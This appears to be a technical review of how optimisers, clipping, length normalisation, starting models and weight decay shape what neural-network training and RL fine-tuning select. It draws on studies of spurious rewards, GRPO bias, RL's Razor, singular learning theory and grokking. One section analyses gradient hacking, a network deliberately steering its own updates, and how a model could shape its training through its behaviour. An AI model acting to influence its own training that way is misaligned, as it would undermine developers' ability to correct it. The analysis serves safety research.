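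Even within one neuron, training does not always leave a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Random initialisation has a positive probability of producing starting values from which training switches the neuron off permanently, and its weights then stop changing while more than one frequency is still present. In the most symmetrical case, every frequency has an equal share of 2/(p − 1). From other starting values, the neuron stays active but responds to only one pair of numbers. The proofs rely on the range where the neuron outputs exactly zero, and the question is still open for neurons whose output is always positive.

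### What keeps a neuron in use

Entire neurons can also fall out of use while the network continues to perform well. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, investigated which neurons stay in use in networks trained on modular addition with p = 31. They estimated the effective number of neurons in a layer from the size aj of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number = (Σ aj)² / Σ aj²

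The effective number of neurons equals the total number if all neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. With the Adam optimiser and weight decay, a layer of 256 neurons had an effective number of about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

The researchers then rescaled the gradients for each neuron's incoming weights to be the same size across all neurons, without changing their direction. The effective number rose to 254. The training loss stayed within a few percent of its earlier value, but accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Every version used the same method of adding angles.

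Sager and colleagues identified the cause with two further experiments. In one, they rescaled each neuron's weight decay and left the gradients alone, and nearly all the neurons stayed in use. In the other, they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to weight decay, and many neurons again fell out of use. A neuron therefore survives if its gradient is large compared with its weight decay. The gradient depends on the loss but weight decay does not, so the optimiser partly determines which neurons survive.

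This selection among similarly scoring networks affected later learning. A network with many unused neurons learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, while one that used all its neurons took 1,540. Much of the advantage came from the unused neurons, which were available for the new task. However, the network that used all its neurons was more robust when the researchers deleted some at random.

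### Competition against the loss, or among useful parts?

None of the modular-addition studies found a component that survived while making the network perform worse. The surviving circles were useful, and they worked together. When Ding and colleagues kept only some of a trained network's circles, the network failed with one, still had a high loss with two, and had nearly zero loss with three. They also started training with only the strongest frequency present, and training revived others until the network had four. When they started with the two strongest, those two were enough. The frequencies competed only in the sense that the network needed a few of them and many could have filled that role.

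Weight decay can remove parts of a network that would have been useful. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Sager and colleagues found that 24% of the units in certain layers were nearly unused. Balancing each unit's weight decay cut this to 1.3% and lowered the loss on text outside the training data, so the original training had left useful capacity idle. Weight decay had suppressed those units, and nothing in the study suggests that other units had driven them out to protect themselves.

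Showing that components compete against the loss would take more evidence than this. Researchers could delete a component from a trained network and see whether the training loss falls. But a fall might only mean that the network was at a local minimum, since deletion is a large change and training moves in small steps. Researchers would also have to show that the component's own effects had kept training from removing it. *Tessellating Hills* comes closest so far, but its author designed the loss to produce the effect.

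### Could a network influence its own updates?

In a stronger version of the view, a network could influence its own training on purpose, which researchers call gradient hacking. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture as a large network containing an agent that intentionally changes how the loss depends on the network's parameters, so that training to reduce the loss also serves the agent's own objective. This agent would be a mesa-optimiser that directs training as well as persisting through it.

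There are good reasons to think that this is very hard. Gradient descent calculates the effect of every parameter on the loss at once, including the parameters that make up the agent and those that connect it to the rest of the network. Suppose that an agent adds an error c = g·h to the output, where h comes from inside the agent and g is the weight that connects it to the output. If the loss is c²/2, gradient flow gives

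rate of change of c = −(g² + h²) · c

Training shrinks the agent's signal and its connection at the same time. If g and h are both 1, the error initially falls twice as fast as it would if only one of them could change. Every part of a network receives its gradient from the same loss, so one part has little room to gain at the expense of the whole.

Gradient descent also doesn't track how useful a component used to be, so earlier success doesn't protect a component that starts to raise the loss. A gradient measures only the effects of very small changes, so a much larger loss further away doesn't affect the current update. The searches in Wentworth's examples work differently. Evolution tries random changes and keeps some of them, without first calculating how each gene affects survival. His examples therefore show that self-reinforcing patterns can take over some searches, but they are weak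 evidence of how often this happens in gradient descent.

These arguments count against a component that keeps raising the loss when training could lower it by following the gradient, but they don't rule out everything Wentworth described. In *Tessellating Hills*, gradient descent adjusts every coordinate, including those that strengthen the hills, and the search still ends in a poor valley. A self-reinforcing pattern can therefore block progress without shielding any of its parts from the gradient.

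EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion about building an example of gradient hacking by hand. The discussion produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. People's failure to build an example is only modest evidence about whether training could produce one.

The case against gradient hacking is strongest for an idealised gradient descent on data that the network can't affect. Real training takes finite steps and uses noisy gradients, and a component that barely changes the loss may last for a whole run. In reinforcement learning, the model's responses also determine which actions receive a reward, and therefore which updates follow. A model could influence its training this way without any part of it resisting gradient updates. That influence would work through the model's behaviour, so it fits Mallen and Shlegeris's account of patterns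 whose actions lead to their own reinforcement.

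## When the update rule and the starting model outweigh the reward

Williams proved that policy-gradient updates never point away from higher expected reward on average. But training applies an update computed from the responses the network happened to sample, not the average update, and modern algorithms clip and rescale it first. Both the sampling and these adjustments can change a policy in ways that the reward does not explain.

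### Chance drift between equally rewarded actions

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1. It has one adjustable number for each action, and A's number minus B's is the logit of A's probability. Both numbers start at 0, so A's probability starts at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.1 and there is no baseline.

If the network samples A, the update raises A's number by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and lowers B's by the same amount. The logit is now 0.1, which makes A's probability about 0.525. If the network samples B, the logit becomes −0.1 and A's probability about 0.475. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected change in the logit is zero, but each run moves one way or the other, and its next update starts from there. After 100 updates, the logit is typically a little under 1 away from zero, so one action has a probability of about 0.7 and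 the other about 0.3. Which action becomes more likely is due to chance alone, as when genetic drift spreads a neutral gene. The reward is correct and regret is zero throughout.

Subtracting the average reward removes the effect when every response earns 1, because every advantage is then 0 and the policy doesn't change. The effect can remain if the policy also has a wrong action, C, that earns 0. If a group of four responses contains A twice, B once and C once, the average reward is 0.75. Each right response then has an advantage of 0.25, but A is reinforced twice and B only once. Sampling luck can therefore still favour one right action over another until the wrong answers have disappeared.

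A baseline also fails to stop the drift if the reward is random, because the advantages then differ by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed two actions that each earn 0 or 1 on a coin toss. They calculated that entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, is expected to fall when the more likely action has a probability below 0.824 and to rise when the probability is above that. Random rewards therefore tend to make an evenly split policy uneven, but they also tend to make a very lopsided policy more even.

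### Random rewards that raised test scores

Training can improve a language model even when its rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common group-based method. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. In other model families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, however, random rewards often produced no gain.

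Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions as Python-like code without running it, and they tend to be more accurate when they write this way. The share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% under rewards unrelated to it. A reward assigned by coin toss doesn't favour common behaviour over rare behaviour, so something else in the training must have.

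The researchers attribute this effect to clipping, which keeps the policy from moving too far, since GRPO can take several updates on the same batch of responses. For each token (a word or part of a word), GRPO divides the current probability by the probability the token had when the model generated it. If the advantage is positive and this ratio exceeds 1.2, GRPO stops pushing the token's probability up. A token that started at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token that started at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so the limit never applies to it.

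Random rewards push both tokens up as often as down. The upper limit cuts short some of the rare token's gains but none of the common token's, so the common token can gain over many updates. A lower limit, at 0.8 times the old probability, cuts short some of the losses and has the opposite effect, but the upper limit has the larger effect with the usual settings.

Experimental results conflict on whether clipping causes the gains. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 maths models with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Performance changed with true rewards but not with random ones. They attribute the odd results of GRPO and its predecessor PPO to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation.

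Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The comparison of sizes is not very convincing because it ignores how the updates add up. With random rewards, the unclipped part has a random sign, so after n updates it adds up to about 17√n. A steady push of size 1 adds up to n, which is larger after 289 updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence because they show gains where the proposed cause was absent, but they are hard to reconcile with the RLOO and REBEL results. Those algorithms also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but it is unclear how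 this could matter, since random rewards make the advantages symmetric around zero with or without the division.

Chen and colleagues did measure one effect of clipping, on entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so the greater confidence that comes with lower entropy can't fully explain the gains either.

### Contamination and model strength

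A simpler explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast: random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but gave Llama3.1-8B-Instruct little or no benefit. It then gave models the first part of MATH-500 problems and asked them to write the rest. The Qwen model reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.60% of cases and the Llama model in 3.80%. If Qwen's training data included the problems and their solutions, random updates might only have made it more likely to recall them. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the paper found steady gains only with accurate rewards.

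Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. The same study found that the official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, greatly reduced the accuracy of Qwen's base models. A model that starts with the wrong template can improve just by adapting to it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

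Chen and colleagues argue that a model's strength matters more than contamination. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though its gradients exploded about 50 steps later. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not improve similarly. When the team switched to harder problems from past AIME competitions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much, while stronger models still gained.

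These comparisons show that contamination isn't enough to produce the effect. The effect may still require contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of it in both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama.

Their theoretical argument is also weaker than their experiments. They consider a group of G responses, of which c are correct, and ask how much total advantage the correct responses lose when coin tosses replace the true rewards. The expected loss is

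c(G − c) / G

For 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if either 12 or 4 are. It therefore isn't always smaller for stronger models, although Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage. The loss also equals the entire advantage that the correct responses would have had under true rewards, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula for the variance has the same shape, which could explain why accuracy fluctuates less in models that are usually right, but not why accuracy rises.

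### Two learners with the same responses and rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model that learns from the model that writes the responses. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from shortly after it moved to a more selective mixture that included task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned rewards at random. They then trained each checkpoint on both sets of responses, keeping the rewards and the starting values of the added weights the same. They ran each combination 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

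| Source of responses | Learner | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

Within each pair of rows, coin tosses rewarded the same responses, so the difference must come from the learner. The problems were synthetic, so leaked test questions can't fully explain the gains, although the later checkpoint had presumably been trained on more text like them.

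The size of the difference is harder to interpret because random changes can raise average accuracy by themselves. Suppose random updates move the logit of a model's accuracy up or down by 1 with equal chance. A model that starts at 13.5% ends at 29.8% or 5.4%, an average gain of about 4 points. A model that starts at 2.5% gains only about 1 point. Some of the later checkpoint's larger gain could therefore come from its higher starting accuracy. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference, because the later learner's best run also raised the logit more. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, it raised the logit by 3.2, compared with 1.4 for the earlier learner's best run. On the later checkpoint's responses, the increases were much closer, at 2.1 and 1.8.

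In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised a checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have been learning arithmetic, because the prompts contained no problems to solve. The updates more likely strengthened a way of responding to maths instructions that the model already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the change might be shallow, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

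Training with random rewards is also unreliable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, its mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. True rewards were far more effective where the model could learn from them. The checkpoint from the end of the main training gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

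No single explanation covers all these results. Contamination probably inflated the original figure for Qwen, but later experiments show that similar gains can occur on synthetic problems. In each case, the starting model already had a useful behaviour that random updates could strengthen. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as controls. Without such a control, researchers can easily credit the reward with a gain that came from the starting model.

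### Why a long wrong answer can get off lightly

Clipping affects an update only when a limit is active, but GRPO's original formula also has a bias that affects every update on responses of unequal length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) identified this bias. The policy-gradient rule gives every token in a response the same advantage, but GRPO also divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens in the response.

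For example, a group of four responses might have two right and two wrong. The mean reward and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so the right responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. One wrong response has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000.

| Response | Weight per token with division by length | Weight per token without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 |

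With the division by response length, each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one receives. This matters most for the tokens that commit the model to a long or a short attempt. If the first token of a response largely determines its length, the update discourages the short wrong attempt ten times as strongly as the long one, so the model's wrong answers become longer. Among right answers, the model shifts towards shorter ones, because the update reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

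The reward correctly gives both wrong answers the same score. The update rule alone would favour longer wrong answers, even though a model that writes them might appear to be learning to think harder about difficult problems. This bias may not explain all growth in response length, since longer reasoning can also make answers more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If only one is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24 and the division multiplies every advantage by about 4. Questions the model almost always gets right or wrong therefore count for more than the reward alone would imply. Their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. How best to combine the tokens is still an open question, which Zeng, Huang and colleagues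 (2026) describe as underexplored in *Balanced Aggregation*.

### RL's Razor

The starting model can also determine which of several equally rewarded policies training reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that reinforcement learning tends to reach the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence. Unlike flatness or a small norm, this tie-breaker compares the policies' behaviour rather than their parameters.

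"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" studies how much earlier ability models lose when they learn a new task. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning on examples. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between skill at the new task and performance on unrelated tests. At the same level of new skill, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

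Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment in which different solutions earned the same reward. They trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even answer counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd answer for an odd one. For a picture of a 2, the network could answer 2, 4 or any other even digit and earn full reward. The researchers measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

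The KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted this loss well. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in the small network, whichever training method was used, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the parameters was a much poorer predictor, explaining between 34% and 58% in the small network, depending on how it was measured.

One experiment tested whether staying close to the starting policy is itself what reduces forgetting. It used supervised training on the correct labels calculated to keep the network closest to that policy. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the policy it reaches and not from anything else about the method.

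Reinforcement learning might keep a model close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own responses, or because it also trains on wrong ones, as Lai and colleagues suggested at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations separately on the chemistry task and found that training on the model's own responses, called on-policy training, was the important part. A method that learned only from the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from right and wrong examples from elsewhere behaved like ordinary supervised training.

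The theoretical argument starts from a policy that gives probabilities of 0.4 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.4 to C, where A and B are right and C is wrong. If we sample from it and keep only the right answers, we get A two thirds of the time and B one third. This filtered policy has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any policy that is always right, because it leaves the ratio between A and B unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues treat a policy-gradient update as a small step towards such a filtered policy. They prove that repeated steps lead to the closest policy that is always right if the policies the network can represent form a convex set and some further conditions hold. Large neural networks don't generally meet the convexity condition.

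Even with three actions, an ordinary gradient step doesn't preserve the ratio between A and B. If each action has its own adjustable number, that number changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. A and B have the same advantage, but A is twice as probable, so its number rises twice as fast at first. If training follows this rule in very small steps until the policy is right 99% of the time, A ends with a probability of about 0.88 and B with about 0.11, a ratio of 8 to 1. The KL divergence from the start is then 0.59, compared with 0.46 for the closest policy that is equally accurate. A natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, would raise both numbers equally and keep the ratio at 2 to 1.

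The bias towards the starting model is therefore real but only approximate for ordinary updates. These updates also exaggerate whatever the model already preferred, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* examines. The theorem and the experiments use KL divergence in opposite directions. The theorem minimises KL(π‖π0), where π0 is the starting policy and π the new one, while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0‖π). The two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment, but they can differ greatly, and KL(π0‖π) grows without limit as the probability of C approaches zero.

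Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. If it does, a bias towards the starting model preserves useful skills that the reward never measures, but it should also preserve bad habits that don't affect the reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that rounding can block updates. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues saw this only when they stored the parameters in a low-precision format, which rounded many small changes away. In a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the parameters.

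### Why a more accurate reward can train a worse policy

Despite these biases, reward usually has a strong influence on training, even when the grader is unreliable. If a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduced the difference to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without reversals. When they reversed half of the rewards, the model learned nothing. The starting model also mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

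A completely accurate reward can also lead to slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain this with the same product of probability and advantage. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.2, and 79 other answers each earn −1 and have a probability of 0.01. The expected reward is −0.62, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. Multiplying each advantage by its answer's probability gives a rate of 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one.

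The mediocre answer gains probability so fast that the best answer's probability initially falls by about 3.8% per unit of time. If a faulty grader gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer has a positive advantage. Its probability then grows by about 2.1% per unit of time, so the less accurate reward leads more directly to the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Under the accurate reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer, where the gradient almost vanishes. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and answers that don't share features. If the best and mediocre answers do share features, progress on one can help the other and the delay may not occur. If their features conflict, the policy may never reach the best answer.

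The researchers found a similar effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, presumably because a model that rarely follows both instructions rarely earns any reward.

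Many developers use reward models that learn to imitate human preferences, and they usually judge these models by how often they rank two answers correctly. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They also tried a measure that ignores ranking errors among answers scoring below the policy's average, because such answers generally don't gain probability. This usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to the policy it will produce, which also depends on the answers the starting model is likely to give.

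## Whether longer training restores the reward's choice

Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can spend an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre answer before it reaches the best one. Sometimes training does get there eventually, and the optimiser and the starting model affect roughly only how long it takes. In other cases longer training makes no difference, or it moves a network away from the behaviour its developers want, even though the reward or loss is correct.

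### A trade-off that changes with experience

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, describes an idealised Bayesian learner that spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). In their version, the learner multiplies each setting's initial probability by exp(−nG), where n is the number of episodes so far and G is the setting's regret estimated from those episodes.

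A region of parameter space can then have a high total probability because its settings have low regret, or because many of them are nearly as good as the best one in the region. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property. As ε shrinks, the fraction of randomly chosen settings near a solution whose regret is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

If regret rises as w² around a solution with one parameter w, it stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If it rises as w⁴, λ is 1/4. Ten parameters that each add a squared term give a λ of 5, and a parameter with no effect on regret adds nothing. A solution with a low λ therefore leaves many parameters free or nearly free, so it is simple in this sense. λ differs from sharpness. The curves w² and 100w² have the same λ, although the second is 100 times as sharp, because the factor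 of 100 only multiplies the fraction of nearby parameter values with regret below ε by a constant.

After n episodes, the learner can hardly distinguish settings whose regret differs by less than about 1/n. These make up about n^(−λ) of the neighbourhood, so the region's total probability is roughly e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy:

F = nG + λ · log n

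The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The regret term in the free energy grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 2, and a complex one has no regret and a λ of 12. The two free energies are equal when 0.10n = 10 · log n, so n is about 647.

| Episodes | F, simple policy | F, complex policy | Which the learner favours |
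|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 55.3 | Simple, overwhelmingly |
| 600 | 72.8 | 76.8 | Simple, by about 53 to 1 |
| 647 | 77.7 | 77.7 | Neither |
| 700 | 83.1 | 78.6 | Complex, by about 89 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 82.9 | Complex, overwhelmingly |

For the first 647 episodes the odds favour the policy that earns less, and then they switch abruptly to the one that earns more. This calculation leaves out smaller terms, including the learner's initial probabilities, which could make the switch happen earlier or later.

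In this theory, enough experience does lead to the policy with the higher reward, but the number of episodes needed grows as the simple policy's regret shrinks. If that regret were 0.01, the crossover would come after about 9,100 episodes, and with a regret of 0.001 it would take about 117,000. A policy that is perfect except for failing one episode in 1,000 has a regret of 0.001.

The theorem assumes that no single episode can beat the best achievable average from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails if chance affects the reward. For a policy that is the best only among nearby policies, like the simple one here, the formula needs a further condition that researchers would have to check case by case.

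### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues looked for such transitions in ordinary gradient training. Their network steers a mouse towards cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese earns 1, multiplied by γ for every step after the first, and running out of time earns nothing. In one set of 25 runs, γ was 0.98. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. They used the plain policy-gradient rule without a baseline. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so they could calculate regret exactly.

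The policy usually developed in three stages. The table gives the average estimate of λ in each stage, for these runs and for another 23 networks with γ = 0.975 and the cheese in the corner in 32% of episodes.

| Stage | What the mouse does | λ, corner in 40% | λ, corner in 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 31 |
| Corner-bound | Moves only up or left, but passes through the cheese if it can | 126 | 107 |
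| Goal-directed | Moves straight to the cheese | 329 | 562 |

The drifting mouse always ends up in the corner, but unlike the corner-bound mouse, it wastes half its moves once it reaches a wall. Even so, a mouse that moves only up and left can reach cheese on a random square in only about 29% of possible arrangements. With the cheese in the corner 40% of the time, it succeeds in about 57.5% of all episodes.

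Regret fell in steps, and the estimate of λ rose in steps at the same times. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". They also checked whether λ was just regret on another scale. If it were, the averages for the three stages would lie on a straight line, but they did not.

Of the 25 runs, 23 showed all three stages. The other two did not necessarily end at a worse policy, because the automatic rule for detecting stages can miss a short one. A few runs also paused at a different partial solution, which was optimal only when the cheese was on one side of the mouse. The researchers chose the settings for the 23 other networks because those settings produced both transitions most often, so the full sequence was less common under other settings.

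In every run, λ fell gradually during the goal-directed stage, although the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. If so, training kept selecting among parameter settings after the reward had stopped distinguishing between them. The sum of the squared parameters can't explain the decline, because it rose throughout training.

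### How far the ideal learner resembles gradient training

The ideal learner compares all regions at once, so it can shift probability between two regions however far apart they are. Gradient training has to move a single parameter vector between them in small steps and may get stuck on the way. Elliott and colleagues equate n with the number of episodes training has used so far, and they say the exact relationship between the ideal learner and gradient training is an open problem.

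The staircases fit the theory, but they would also appear if simple policies were just quicker to learn. The network would then switch from the corner-bound policy as soon as it had learned a better one, and the reward would never have to outweigh a preference for simplicity.

The timing of the transitions is a harder test. According to the theory, a transition should come sooner if it brings a larger gain in reward. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of updates needed to go from drifting to corner-bound closely followed

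−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

where α is the share of episodes with the cheese on a random square. When γ is close to 1, a shorter path is worth little extra, so the gain is smaller, and raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 indeed delays the transition by about 1,000 updates. The effect of α is more awkward. The researchers argue that random placement increases the incentive to stop drifting, yet raising α from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 69 updates. The coefficients also depend on α, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that the size of the incentive alone doesn't set the timing.

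Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. To estimate it, researchers start from the trained parameters and take many small, noisy gradient steps, while a weak pull keeps the parameters near where they began. They measure how much worse the network performs, on average, over these steps than it did at the start. One estimate for the mouse used five runs of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step, for a total of 144 million episodes.

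The result depends on the settings of the walk. If the pull is too weak, the parameters may drift to an even better policy, which turns the measurement into more training, or to one so bad that regret hardly varies. If the pull is too strong, noise hides the small differences in regret. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) tested the method on deep linear networks, where the true value is known from theory, and found that the right step size varied between networks and even between regions of one network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the settings to get stable estimates, and its step size was six times as large in one experiment as in another. The order of the three stages in the mouse experiment seems trustworthy, since it was the same in both sets of runs. The values are less trustworthy, because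 those for the goal-directed stage differ by 70% and it isn't clear how much of that difference comes from the training settings.

### Grokking and its reversal

An experiment that starts training from the better solution can distinguish what is quick to learn from what training favours in the long run. Research on grokking, in which a model switches late in training from memorised answers to a general rule, includes such an experiment.

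Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorising is fast to learn but inefficient. They call a circuit (an internal mechanism that turns inputs into output scores) efficient if it produces large scores with a small parameter norm. Even when a network already answers every training example correctly, larger scores still lower the usual loss by making the network more confident. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the parameters. Together, these pressures favour the general circuit because it can produce the same scores with a smaller norm, so once it has formed, training strengthens it and weakens the memorising one.

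The argument therefore depends on a circuit that generalises, is more efficient and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with two fixed circuits whose strengths training could adjust. The simulation showed grokking when all three conditions held. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the network generalised immediately.

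Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because every extra example is another fact to store, whereas a general rule stays the same size for ten examples or ten thousand. There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, for which there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that the general circuit produced nearly all of their output. To reach the same scores, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the data grew, and the general ones did not.

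The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned if it is then trained on too little data. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs until they had learned the rule, then continuing on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The further training replaced the rule with memorised answers, even though every label in the subset was correct and fitted the rule. The size at which this happened was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory also predicts, because weight decay penalises both circuits by the same measure.

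Close to the critical size, some networks generalised only partly. In at least six of 200 runs on slightly larger datasets, accuracy rose late in training but ended at a partial level, 83% in one example. Other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully, so a long plateau is poor evidence that training has finished.

Ungrokking is evidence against the idea that grokking depends only on which circuit is learned faster, because the network had already learned the general circuit. The theory's main gap is that it doesn't fully explain why grokking also occurs, though more slowly, without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that some other bias, such as the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, has a similar effect. They also doubt that the transition would be as sharp on realistic tasks, where many circuits of varying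 speed and efficiency contribute to performance.

### A general skill that appears and then fades

Longer training on unchanged data can remove a general skill such as in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the parameters. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this skill in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore label the ninth image either by matching it to others in the sequence or by remembering each character's label.

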